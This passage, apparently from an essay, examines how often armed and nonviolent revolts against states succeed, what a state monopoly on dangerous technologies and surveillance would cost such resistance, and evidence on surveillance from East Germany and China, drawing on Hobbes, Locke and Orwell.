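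The main reason for caution about applying these results to a revolt at home is that the paper's examples of defeat include occupying powers, such as the United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Britain in Aden. Each of those governments could withdraw and survive, but a tyrant fighting in his own capital has nowhere to go and will endure far greater losses before giving in. Welsh asks why an army that could not crush the insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan should succeed in the much larger United States. Part of the answer is that it would be fighting for its own government's existence, in a country whose language and geography it knows.

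Two more conditions, popular support and the army's loyalty, are hard to measure in advance. Lyall and Wilson treat popular support as the real object of a guerrilla war, since even passive support can keep a militarily beaten movement alive. The army's loyalty is hard to judge before a war begins because soldiers often discover what they are willing to do only when they receive the order. It is also unclear whether democracies are at a disadvantage against insurgents. Lyall and Wilson found that more democratic states did worse after 1945, but Zhukov, using almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found some evidence that democracies do better.

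### Armed and unarmed campaigns

Citizens who cannot defeat a state by force may still succeed without violence. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent, according to the article's summary, quoted in Common Dreams (2008). Chenoweth later gave similar figures of about 50 and 25 per cent for 1900 to 2015 in Diplomatic Courier. The campaigns aimed to remove a national leader, expel an occupier or secede, and they counted as successful only if they achieved that aim in full, which is a stricter test than forcing a concession.

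Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, attribute the difference mainly to the number of participants. Far more people can join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large and varied movement is more likely to win over people the regime depends on, including members of its armed forces. Unarmed campaigns also seem less dangerous for those who take part. Between 1955 and 2013, governments carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones, according to figures from Chenoweth reported by Waging Nonviolence (2017). Some of that gap may arise because people are more likely to take up arms against the most brutal regimes.

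Nonviolent and violent revolutions have both become less successful. In Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the success rate since 2010 is below 34 per cent for nonviolent revolutions and about 8 per cent for violent ones. Chenoweth attributes the decline in nonviolent success to cleverer governments and to changes in the movements themselves. The figure for violent revolutions may be slightly too low, since the insurgencies in Afghanistan and Syria were undecided when the essay appeared and have since won.

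The comparison is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the book's data. They report that some results were misreported in the book's favour, and that others change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the cross-national data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026, and in August they released a working paper, calling the evidence "surprisingly strong" in its title, as listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page.

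If the critics are right, unarmed campaigns lose their clear advantage, but the success rate of armed campaigns does not change. About one in four armed campaigns achieved its aim over the twentieth century. This is lower than the 38 per cent of state defeats in the earlier table, partly because the two datasets cover different conflicts and periods and define success differently.

### The revolts that nobody counted

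All these success rates leave out many failures. A revolt that the police end in a week never reaches 1,000 battle deaths, so it isn't counted in a dataset of insurgencies. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that their list of 105 insurgencies before 1900 is surely too short, especially if states wiped out some rebel groups completely. They point out that adding those cases would make the contrast with the twentieth century even greater. But failures are missing from the twentieth century too, and those cases matter most to anyone considering a rebellion.

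Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 armed groups form and the police break up 900 of them before any serious fighting. If 38 of the remaining 100 win, a historian's dataset of guerrilla wars will show a success rate of 38 per cent, although only 3.8 per cent of the groups that formed succeeded. States with competent police may rarely or never appear in the dataset, because they seldom let a conflict get that far. This is probably the best explanation of how Lindsey can be roughly right about rich states while rebels still win a good share of recorded wars.

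The same problem affects the comparison between methods. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reproduced the book's results on nonviolent effectiveness, then used simulations to test how sensitive they are to overlooked cases. He calls this a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. A peaceful movement that never draws a crowd is as easy to overlook as a guerrilla band that never leaves the forest. If researchers miss more of one method's failures, the comparison will favour that method.

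A movement's choice of methods also depends on its circumstances. Syrians began with peaceful demonstrations in 2011, and many took up arms only after the government shot at them. If movements often turn to violence only after a government has defeated peaceful opposition, violence will have a poor record even where it was the better choice.

### Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024

Two recent rebel victories might suggest the balance has shifted back toward rebels. The Taliban captured the first provincial capital of their final offensive on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August. In Syria, a coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December, when President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. In each case, a government army that was much larger on paper collapsed in less than two weeks.

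The speed of these victories is misleading, because the Taliban had been fighting for almost twenty years and the Syrian opposition for thirteen. The Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, and the Syrian rebels had one in Idlib, a province they held on the Turkish border, where Turkish troops helped to deter government attacks. Both groups had built disciplined organisations with their own money, commanders and courts, unlike a population of private gun owners who rise up together.

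Their opponents also depended on foreigners. The Afghan army relied on American air power and on contractors who maintained its aircraft, and it lost both when the United States withdrew. Many of its soldiers existed only on the payroll, and local commanders negotiated surrenders when they saw nobody was coming to help. Assad had survived since 2015 with the help of Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters. By late 2024, Russia was focused on its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. His conscripts were poor and exhausted, and many went home.

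Syria is more relevant to tyranny than Afghanistan is. The Taliban fought a foreign army and the government it protected, whereas the Syrian rebels overthrew a domestic dictator with a large secret police. Their victory shows that force can still topple a brutal and well-armed regime, but the war killed hundreds of thousands of people and drove about half the population from their homes.

We can learn little from either case about a rich state whose army stays loyal and needs no foreign patron. Northern Ireland is a closer comparison. From 1969 the Provisional IRA fought one of the world's richest states with weapons from Libya, money from American sympathisers and a refuge across the Irish border. The conflict killed about 3,500 people over three decades, and Britain did not withdraw. The 1998 agreement gave republicans a share in a regional government and a path to Irish unity by referendum.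 That would be a draw under Lyall and Wilson's definitions. The IRA won real concessions, but from a democracy restrained by its voters and courts, and a tyranny might have fought more ruthlessly.

The most likely way for armed citizens to defeat a rich state is therefore for part of its army to change sides or stay in barracks. Private weapons may help by making repression harder, though they may also frighten soldiers into uniting behind the government. If machines replace the soldiers, citizens could lose this way of winning.

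### Gun ownership and political freedom

Instead of studying wars, researchers can ask whether armed populations are freer in ordinary times. In 2008, Carlisle Moody, Howard Nemerov and David Kopel, a prominent advocate of gun rights, compared 59 countries. They found that the countries with the most guns per person tended to have more political and economic freedom, more wealth and less corruption. But countries with a moderate number of guns did no better than those with the fewest.

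Individual countries poorly fit the pattern of armed populations being freer. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that civilians owned about 120 guns per 100 people in the United States and about 53 in Yemen, the two highest national rates. Yemen was in a civil war at the time. Japan, with fewer than one gun per 100 people, is a stable democracy. Welsh similarly observes that armed populations often seem freer, but that nearly everyone is also armed in most failed states.

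Such comparisons can't show that guns protect freedom, because the two could go together even if guns never deterred a tyrant. People in rich countries can afford more guns, and those countries are more often democratic for reasons unrelated to guns. Freedom may also lead to gun ownership, because a government that trusts its citizens lets them own guns while a dictator who fears revolt confiscates them. Much of the evidence consists of rough estimates of illegal or unregistered weapons, and a sample of 59 countries is too small to separate these explanations.

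Changes within one country are more informative, though there are few of them. Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 firearms after a massacre in 1996, and Britain banned nearly all private handguns the following year. Both have remained democracies. Disarmament is therefore unlikely to lead quickly to tyranny in a country with working courts and elections, but we cannot learn from these cases what would happen if those institutions failed.

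### What rebels do after they win

Even a successful rebellion protects liberty only if the winners govern better than the people they removed. The chance that an armed revolt produces a freer government is the chance that it wins multiplied by the chance that its leaders then allow freedom. If a quarter of revolts won and a fifth of those (an invented figure) produced a freer government, the overall chance would be 5 per cent.

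The second factor seems to be low. Lyall and Wilson give Vietnam, Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, Aden and the Chinese civil war as examples of a state's defeat. Communist parties took sole power in Vietnam and China, and a Marxist one-party state replaced British rule in Aden. The Afghan rebels fought each other until the Taliban captured Kabul. None of these victories led to lasting political freedom, though national independence was a real gain for many of the people involved. The four cases are not a random sample.

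*Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine's notes on Chenoweth and Stephan's book, reports that countries where nonviolent campaigns succeeded were much more likely to become durable and peaceful democracies than countries that had experienced violence. A guerrilla army needs secrecy, hierarchy and people who are good at killing, and its commanders still have the army after the war, while a movement built on strikes and boycotts has to keep many different groups cooperating. But part of the difference may come from where the campaigns took place, since a poor and bitterly divided country is both more likely to have a civil war and less likely to become a democracy after one.

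The recent victories do little to improve the record. The Taliban abolished elections and barred girls from secondary school. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, signed an interim constitution in March 2025 that gave him wide powers for a five-year transition. That month, fighters, including government forces, killed more than a thousand people on the Syrian coast, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority.

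Costa Rica is one exception. In 1948 its legislature annulled a presidential election that the opposition had won, and rebels under José Figueres defeated the government in a civil war of about six weeks. Figueres ruled by decree for 18 months, abolished the army and then handed power to the man who had won the election. Costa Rica has been a democracy ever since. But Figueres faced a small, weak army and had arms from Guatemala, and the country already had decades of experience with elections.

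## What would armed resistance lose under the monopoly?

Armed revolts against modern states usually fail, but they succeed often enough that losing the option could matter. A state monopoly could weaken them in two ways. The *weapons loss* is whatever rebels could have done with the forbidden technology. The *detection loss* is whatever they could no longer do in secret, such as meeting, making payments, training and buying arms, because the surveillance that enforces the ban would also expose these activities.

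Rebels can lose their weapons without losing their secrecy, or the reverse. If a government bans private work on dangerous pathogens and enforces the ban by inspecting laboratories, rebels lose a weapon but can still meet in secret. If it makes everyone wear a camera but lets people keep their rifles, rebels are still armed but can no longer meet in secret. William Peden, commenting on *The Case for Tyranny*, imagined a chip in everyone's brain that would put them in a coma when they were about to misuse a world-ending technology. He pointed out that the chip could also work on people who "pursued revolutionary actions".

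### What rebels could do with the forbidden weapons

Most rebels want to govern all or part of the country they are fighting in. A weapon that kills hundreds of thousands of people is of little use to them, because it would destroy the cities they hope to rule and kill many of their own supporters. A contagious pathogen would be even less useful, since nobody could keep it on the government's side of the front line. Rebels who used either would also risk losing their foreign backers. In Lyall and Wilson's data, the combination of foreign aid and a refuge across the border helped rebels most.

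The groups most interested in killing on that scale have had other aims. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and emerge from it as a new Christ, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman 2023) treats the destruction of humanity by terrorists as a separate problem. Someone who wants humanity to end, whether for religious reasons or to stop suffering, is not fighting for a country to live in afterwards.

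Rebels who used chemical weapons have gained little from them. In June 1990 the Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka, released chlorine at an army camp. The wind blew some of it back over their own fighters, and they never used gas regularly. Groups that hope to govern usually avoid such weapons, but Islamic State fired mustard gas shells in Syria and Iraq in 2015 and 2016, while it ruled millions of people. The shells killed few, and it still lost its territory. No rebel movement has ever taken power with a nuclear or biological weapon.

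A ban on weapons of mass killing would therefore weaken armed resistance very little. It would also not prevent a more modest use of arms, protecting people from violence that the authorities tolerate. In 1964 Black residents of Jonesboro, Louisiana, founded the Deacons for Defense and Justice, who guarded civil rights workers and Black neighbourhoods against the Ku Klux Klan with ordinary rifles and pistols. Such guards want their enemies to see them, so even losing the ability to hide from surveillance would do them little harm, provided that the government did not use the surveillance to disarm them.

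### Deterrence by threat

Rebels might gain from a weapon of mass destruction without using it. The United States could defeat North Korea's conventional forces, but it has to consider the damage North Korea's nuclear weapons might do first. A rebel province with a few hidden nuclear bombs might keep its own government's army out in the same way.

This would be harder for rebels than for a state. They would have to hide the weapons from a government searching for them and threaten something the ruler cared about, and he might not care about a provincial city full of his opponents. They would also have to convince him that they were willing to kill the people they claimed to represent. The closest real case is a weak test, because it involved radioactive material but no bomb. In November 1995, during Chechnya's first war with Russia, the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told journalists where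 to find a package of caesium that his men had left in a Moscow park. The war went on, and Russia agreed to withdraw only after Chechen fighters with light weapons retook Grozny, the regional capital, in August 1996.

Deterrence also becomes more dangerous as more groups acquire such weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each armed group has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of using its weapon, through malice, error or panic. The chance of at least one use in a year is about 0.5 per cent with five groups and about 63 per cent with 1,000. The monopoly would still be a real loss for a minority that faces extermination. Such a minority has little left to lose, so its threat to use the weapon would be believable and might save it. But no government or market could supply the weapon to such minorities and reliably keep it from groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

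### Drones, encryption and AI models

The case is different if a broad monopoly also restricts goods that rebels need in an ordinary war, such as commercial drones. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, resistance groups turned these drones into small bombers. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used them in an offensive that captured much of northern Shan State. The army then acquired more drones and jamming equipment. A ban enforced from the start would have hurt the rebels much more than the army, because the army would still have had drones.

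A small drone with a grenade kills a few people at a time, so a monopoly meant to prevent mass death doesn't need to cover it. There is a stronger case for covering large autonomous swarms, or drones that can spray a pathogen over a city. How much armed resistance would lose depends on whether legislators can write that distinction into law and whether officials respect it. An official who fears a revolt has a reason to interpret "dangerous" broadly.

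A government might restrict encryption, even though it is not a weapon, because it hides preparations for an attack. It hides preparations for a revolt equally well, so a ban on private encryption would weaken armed resistance almost entirely by making it easier to detect.

A capable AI model that can help with virology can also translate, plan supply routes, interpret satellite pictures and find weaknesses in the government's computers. If licensed companies offer such models as a service, they can refuse questions about pathogens and answer the rest, so rebels keep most of the military benefit. But the company then has a record of what the rebels asked, which the government may be able to demand. A model that runs on the rebels' own computer creates no such record, but anyone who has a copy can try to remove its refusals, which is the main reason for wanting to ban such models. A government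 may therefore be unable to stop the dangerous use of AI without also learning how rebels use it.

### How an unlikely revolt restrains a ruler

Even a revolt that would probably fail can restrain a ruler, because a ruler who loses may lose his power, his fortune and his life. Suppose he is considering some abuse, such as cancelling an election. In a simple model, he goes ahead if

G > p × L, with p = d × w

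where G is what he gains from the abuse and L is what he loses if rebels overthrow him. The chance of overthrow, p, is the chance that opponents organise undetected (d) multiplied by the chance that they win once they have organised (w).

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.5 and w is 0.2, so p is 0.10. If L is 100 units, the ruler refrains from any abuse worth less than 10 units to him, even though he would survive nine times out of ten.

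| Situation | d | w | p | Gain above which abuse pays, if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monopoly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Weapons ban only | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| Surveillance only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Weapons ban and surveillance | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 1.9 |

The weapons ban removes 5 per cent of the deterrent and the surveillance removes 80 per cent. The rebels could hardly make up for the surveillance by fighting better, because with d at 0.1 they would have to be certain of winning to bring p back to 0.10. A wider ban that took away drones and halved w would reduce p to 0.05, a larger drop than the narrow ban causes but a smaller one than the surveillance causes.

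Governments that shoot protesters may have to fight what amounts to an occupation of their own country. A participant in the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on how weapons affect democracy, guessed that these governments lose between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, "which is a lot", and thought this risk is what stops governments from simply shooting. The estimate has no stated source, but a risk of that size would explain why a ruler might take seriously a revolt that would probably fail.

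The model leaves out several important things. Strictly, p should be the *extra* risk of overthrow that the abuse causes. If rebels are equally likely to attack a decent ruler and a brutal one, a ruler gains no safety by behaving well, and the threat does not restrain him. A frightened ruler may also imprison potential rebels first, so a higher p can lead to more repression. He also acts on his own estimate of p, so surveillance that works badly can still embolden him if his advisers tell him it works well.

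Most rulers could also be removed without an armed revolt. Suppose there is a separate 30 per cent chance that courts, voters, strikers or the ruler's own colleagues would remove him after an abuse. Without surveillance, his total chance of removal is 1 − (0.90 × 0.70), or 37 per cent. If surveillance weakens only armed resistance, the total falls to 1 − (0.98 × 0.70), or 31.4 per cent. Losing the armed option therefore reduces a ruler's risk only slightly in a country with strong institutions. Where armed resistance is the only restraint left, his risk falls from 10 per cent to 2. The 31.4 per cent figure is probably too high, because strikers and opposition parties also need to organise, and surveillance could make that harder.

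### Why surveillance hurts groups more than individuals

A revolt needs many people, and any one of them can expose it. Suppose 70 conspirators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, through a careless message or a talkative friend. The chance that the group stays hidden is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.5. If surveillance raises each person's risk to 3.2 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.1. A fairly small increase in the risk per person is therefore enough to move d from 0.5 to 0.1, the two values in the table.

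A lone attacker under the same surveillance still has a 96.8 per cent chance of escaping notice. Moderate surveillance could therefore cripple a conspiracy but do little to stop lone attackers, who are its intended target. Stopping them would require far better surveillance. In the earlier calculation with 8,000 attackers and an easy weapon, the authorities could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. A government with surveillance that good would find almost any conspiracy it looked for.

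Inspectors who read orders for synthetic DNA learn nothing about a secret meeting, however thorough they are, but microphones around everybody's neck would pick up the meeting too. Armed resistance would therefore lose little of its ability to avoid detection under most forms of targeted control, and almost all of it under ubiquitous surveillance, unless something prevents officials from searching the recordings for political opponents.

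Rebels can reduce the loss by dividing into small cells whose members don't know the rest of the organisation, so that one arrest doesn't expose everyone. Some revolts hardly need secrecy. In December 1989 a crowd turned against Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, at a rally he had called to show support for himself. The army changed sides the next day, although his secret police had watched the population closely for decades. Police can discover little in advance about an uprising that starts in public, but such an uprising depends on soldiers refusing to fire.

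### Hobbes and Locke on the same bargain

People argued over whether to accept an overwhelming government for the sake of safety long before these technologies existed. Thomas Hobbes defended the bargain in *Leviathan* (1651), written in the aftermath of the English Civil War. He argued that without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in a war of all against all. Nobody is safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. The only escape, in his view, is for people to agree with one another to authorise an absolute sovereign. The sovereign makes no agreement with the subjects, so they can't accuse him of breaking one, and they have no right to replace him. Hobbes admitted that such a ruler could harm them, but thought the harm scarcely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war.

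Hobbes did allow subjects some limited resistance. A man may resist someone who comes to kill him, even if the sovereign sent the killer, because nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. Rebels who already expect execution may band together for the same reason. Subjects also no longer have to obey a sovereign who can't protect them. On this view, it would be mostly good for rebels to lose access to weapons and the ability to organize undetected, since part of a sovereign's purpose is to prevent conspiracies against the government.

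An essay in Nautilus applies Hobbes's argument to technologies that make mass violence easy. If anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, states can no longer act as referees between their citizens, and the world drifts back towards a war of all against all. Hobbes's premise that the weak can kill the strong was modest in 1651, when a plotter could stab a king but not destroy a city. A technology that let one person kill millions would make the premise much stronger. But Hobbes's argument depends on the alternative to the state being about as bad as a war of all against all, and with today's technologies, the alternative to a surveillance state is far from that.

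John Locke answered this kind of argument in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was arguing against Robert Filmer, a defender of the divine right of kings, but his reply applies equally to Hobbes. Locke wrote that people who leave the state of nature for an absolute ruler are like people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safety "to be devoured by lions". He argued that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is worse off than one exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. He added that people who submit to such a ruler have disarmed themselves and armed him.

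Locke argued that a government holds its power in trust. If it tries to take away its subjects' lives, liberty or property, or to make itself their master, it breaks the trust, and power returns to the people, who may set up a new government. Critics said that this would encourage constant rebellion. Locke replied that people put up with many mistakes and revolt only after "a long train of abuses" shows them what their rulers intend. He called his doctrine the best fence against rebellion, because rulers who know that people may resist have a reason not to provoke them. This resembles the model above, in which the threat of resistance restrains rulers without a war.

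Locke's argument applies most directly to what resistance would lose through detection. He held that people have a right to prevent a tyranny as well as to escape one, because telling them they may act like free men is useless once their chains are on. Someone who agrees with him could object to a surveillance system while a decent government still runs it, because by the time a bad government has taken over, it may be impossible to organise against it.

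But Locke also assumed that individuals can do only limited harm, which may not remain true. He thought the right of resistance was safe because one oppressed man, or a few, could no more overturn a settled state than "a raving mad-man" could. Only a grievance that most people shared would lead to a revolution. His comparison of one commander with 100,000 separate men relies on the same assumption. If any of those men could destroy a city, each would be as dangerous as the commander. Locke's reason for preferring the separate men would no longer hold, but people would be no safer from the commander.

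Huemer's position is surprising because his general view of the state is further from Hobbes's than Locke's is. In his book *The Problem of Political Authority*, he judges governments by the same moral standards as private people and concludes that nobody has a duty to obey them, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. He still holds this view, and in July he published posts on his blog, *Fake Noûs*, about how a society without a government could keep order and resist foreign invasion (Huemer 2026).

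A reader of *The Case for Tyranny* objected that the state is itself an existential risk, because it has historically been the best tool for bringing ruin to whole peoples. Huemer called this "certainly true" and added that it does not tell us what to do about dangerous individuals, and that we need a solution to all the existential risks. His reply is fair, but it leaves Locke's problem unsolved, because citizens who had accepted total monitoring would have little means of forcing officials to remain under it too.

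### Do cheap weapons favour democracy?

The argument so far treats the weapons loss as small, but Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) gives a reason to take it more seriously. Orwell argues that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be despotic, whereas ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. On this view, tanks, battleships and bombers favour tyranny, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades favour democracy. A simple weapon, he writes, "gives claws to the weak", provided that there is no answer to it.

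Orwell believed that the musket made the American and French revolutions possible and that the rifle let even poor nations fight for their independence, but that later inventions all favoured the state over the individual. He recalled a rumour from before Hiroshima that almost anybody would be able to get an atomic bomb, so that a lone lunatic might blow up civilization. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle would have greatly weakened the state's power over the individual. It might have ended the police state, or it might have plunged the world back into barbarism. Because only three or four countries could afford the real bomb, he feared it would take away the exploited classes' remaining power to revolt.

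The cheap bomb he describes is almost the same thing as "easy nukes", and a state monopoly would keep it out of ordinary hands by law instead of by cost. If the theory is right, the monopoly would favour despotism. But muskets favour the side with more supporters, because each one adds a little to the strength of the person who carries it. A bomb as cheap as a bicycle would instead make one fanatic as powerful as a crowd, so the size of a movement would hardly matter. Such a bomb might well destroy a police state, but it would not help the majority to replace it.

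*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* applies the theory to all of recorded history. It summarises the standard account, in which the Roman Republic expanded because it had the best military technology of its time. Later, heavily trained armoured horsemen dominated war, and autocracies found them easier to provide. Gunpowder made large numbers of men decisive again. Mounted nobles could no longer count on crushing a peasant revolt, and they were no match for the mass army Napoleon inherited from the French Revolution.

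The essay mentions two other common explanations for the success of modern democracies. The first is that people accept higher taxes from a government they regard as their own, which pays for stronger armies. The second is that democracies rarely have to fight civil wars, because a movement large enough to have a chance of winning one also has a chance of winning peacefully. On this account, elections let both sides find out who is stronger before anyone fights. The essay then considers whether new weapons will break the link between a government's popularity and its military strength, and the answer depends largely on AI.

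One reader of the essay objected that large numbers of easily replaced peasants had never produced democracy. In this reader's view, free institutions appear when the best soldiers come from a class too large to bribe and wealthy enough to organise, like the heavy infantry of Athens. Another reader pointed to the trireme, an expensive warship that needed skilled rowers, most of them from the middle or lower classes. Athens may have given these men a vote because it needed them at sea. Both objections keep the connection between military service and political power, but they make the cheapness of weapons less important.

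The timing is a bigger problem. Longbows, pikes and gunpowder began to challenge mounted knights around 1200 and had clearly overtaken them by about 1500, as a third reader observed, yet democracy did not follow for centuries. Switzerland fits the theory fairly well, since peasants with pikes and halberds defeated Habsburg knights and several cantons governed themselves through open assemblies. But in France and Spain, kings grew stronger after knights declined, and could afford the cannon that knocked down their nobles' castles.

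Other readers questioned how much any weapon matters by itself. One argued that a government has to live among the people it has conquered, and that without legitimacy it can extract little from a modern economy, however destructive its weapons. They conceded that this would not protect a population whose rulers were willing to kill or expel all of it. Another thought the war in Ukraine had shown that infantry was as important as ever, because drones had reduced the relative value of expensive armour.

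The decades since Orwell wrote also count against a strict version of his theory. States built fleets of jets, missiles and satellites that no rebel group could afford, but the number of democracies rose steeply between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The Kalashnikov, about as cheap and simple as a modern rifle can be, spread through many countries that remained dictatorships or collapsed into civil war. The cost of weapons is therefore at most one of several influences on whether a country is democratic. A weaker version of the theory still gives a reason to keep rifles and small drones outside the monopoly, since their power grows with the number of people who use them. It gives hardly any reason to let private citizens have pathogens or nuclear bombs.

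## What does surveillance do to opposition and repression?

Surveillance that exposes armed conspiracies would also reach people who never take up arms, such as strikers and marchers. Researchers have measured the effects of surveillance in East Germany, China and Syria, but have much less evidence from democracies.

### How monitoring weakens a movement

A dictator's subjects have good reason to lie about what they think of him, so he can't tell determined opponents from people who merely grumble. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that he therefore spends money on welfare and public works to keep the grumblers from joining a revolt. Surveillance lets him identify the determined opponents, who are few but organise the early protests that others might later join. He can then jail them, which costs less than pleasing everybody.

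Surveillance also helps a ruler act early. According to a study of the Guatemalan police that Xu cites, a government can destroy an opposition group by striking repeatedly while the group is still organising in secret, whereas attacks on open protests provoke more dissent. In China, scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices read identity cards. If a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking grievances to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey before a crowd can form that bystanders might join.

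People who are only thinking of joining the opposition may stay at home because they expect the police to identify them. Monitoring deters people only if they know about it, but then they will speak more carefully and the ruler will learn less. Xu expects rulers to publicise a few arrests and conceal the rest. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, likewise describe digital control as largely hidden, with state propaganda making it seem normal. Deterrence may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules, but less so as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

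Finally, a government that knows whom to arrest has less need for indiscriminate violence, such as shooting into crowds or punishing whole villages, which turns neutral people into enemies. According to research that Xu cites, communist Bulgaria replaced mass repression with targeted repression as its security service gathered more detailed information. Targeted repression harms fewer people, but it also makes the regime safer.

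### Why revolutions surprise rulers

In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran explained why almost nobody had foreseen the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. People who hated their governments had been hiding it, and each had a threshold, the number of others who had to show their hatred before that person would.

Suppose ten people in a town hate the government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first person starts, and all ten end up in the street. A neighbouring town is the same, except that the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two others, so the first person protests alone. The day before, nearly everyone in both towns praised the government, so neither the ruler nor the townspeople could have predicted which town would rise.

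Suppose the police in the first town arrest one of the ten in advance. If they choose at random, an average of 4.5 people will still protest, because only people with lower thresholds than the prisoner will turn out. If they arrest the person who would have started, nobody protests. Good information therefore makes a single arrest far more effective, and the ruler could also use it to see trouble coming. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes Chinese officials using their monitoring systems to anticipate and pre-empt protests, and even surges in online opinion.

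A government can learn that people hate it much more easily than it can learn what would make them act. Many people don't know this themselves until they face the choice, and a rumour that the army is wavering can quickly make everyone more willing to act. Surveillance should therefore be better at stopping movements that depend on known organisers than at stopping spontaneous uprisings.

### The Stasi

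East Germany set up its secret police, the Stasi, in February 1950. In June 1953 a wave of strikes and demonstrations took the regime by surprise, and it might have fallen if Soviet troops had not intervened. There was no other major unrest until 1989, according to *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021). By the 1980s, about one East German in a hundred secretly informed for the Stasi while keeping an ordinary job.

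This long calm had other causes besides surveillance. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, had left by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall, and they presumably included many of the most discontented. People also remembered the Soviet tanks, but by 1989 Moscow was no longer willing to send them. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had files on the leading dissidents, but these were little help against a crowd that size. The securityforces held back, and the Wall opened a month later.

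The Stasi's informers did lasting damage. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared counties on either side of East Germany's internal district borders. The central government made nearly all policy, but each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance, so neighbouring counties could be alike in most ways but have very different numbers of informers. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average, lowered people's trust in strangers after reunification by 0.1 standard deviations. People in counties with that many more informers were also less interested in politics, less inclined to vote and earned €84 a month less.

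The effect on trust is modest and would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. It still matters because it outlasted the Stasi, and because people who distrust strangers are harder to organise under any government.

Cameras may not cause the same harm as Stasi informers, who betrayed their own friends and colleagues. Xu suggests that dictators now avoid large networks of informers partly because these networks damage trust and economic growth, and partly because a large secret police might turn against them. Digital surveillance may therefore harm society less, which would also give rulers less reason to refrain from it.

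### China's police databases and cameras

China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system, reached some places earlier than others, so Xu could compare counties with and without it. The first phase joined population databases to identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures (groups of counties) had completed it by 2005, and about 280 finished later. In the early group, county spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method.

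The second phase added street cameras, which began operating in 660 pilot counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. The cameras led to about 0.1 extra political detentions per county per year. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. Of the 4,531 detentions in the data, 82 per cent involved political offences such as speech, association or spreading information.

Xu also found that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending, so higher security spending can't account for all of it. Xu interprets this to mean that officials who could find their opponents had less reason to win everyone else's support through public spending. If so, surveillance also harms people who would never have protested, because less is spent on them.

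The data are imperfect because the human rights groups that compiled the lists of prisoners must have missed some, and because security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more people than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that the dissidents had learned to hide.

More arrests do not necessarily lead to fewer protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this using 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition technology in the next quarter.

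It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the police buy most of it where unrest is worst. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied unrest linked to the weather, which officials don't control. Some weather conditions make unrest more likely when other parts of the country are already restless, and the researchers measured how much extra unrest these conditions produced in prefectures with different amounts of equipment. The table shows the results for a prefecture with one standard deviation more of each kind of equipment.

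| Equipment | Effect on the unrest that such weather produces |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Cut by a quarter |
| Police facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras | Cut by about half |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | No clear reduction |

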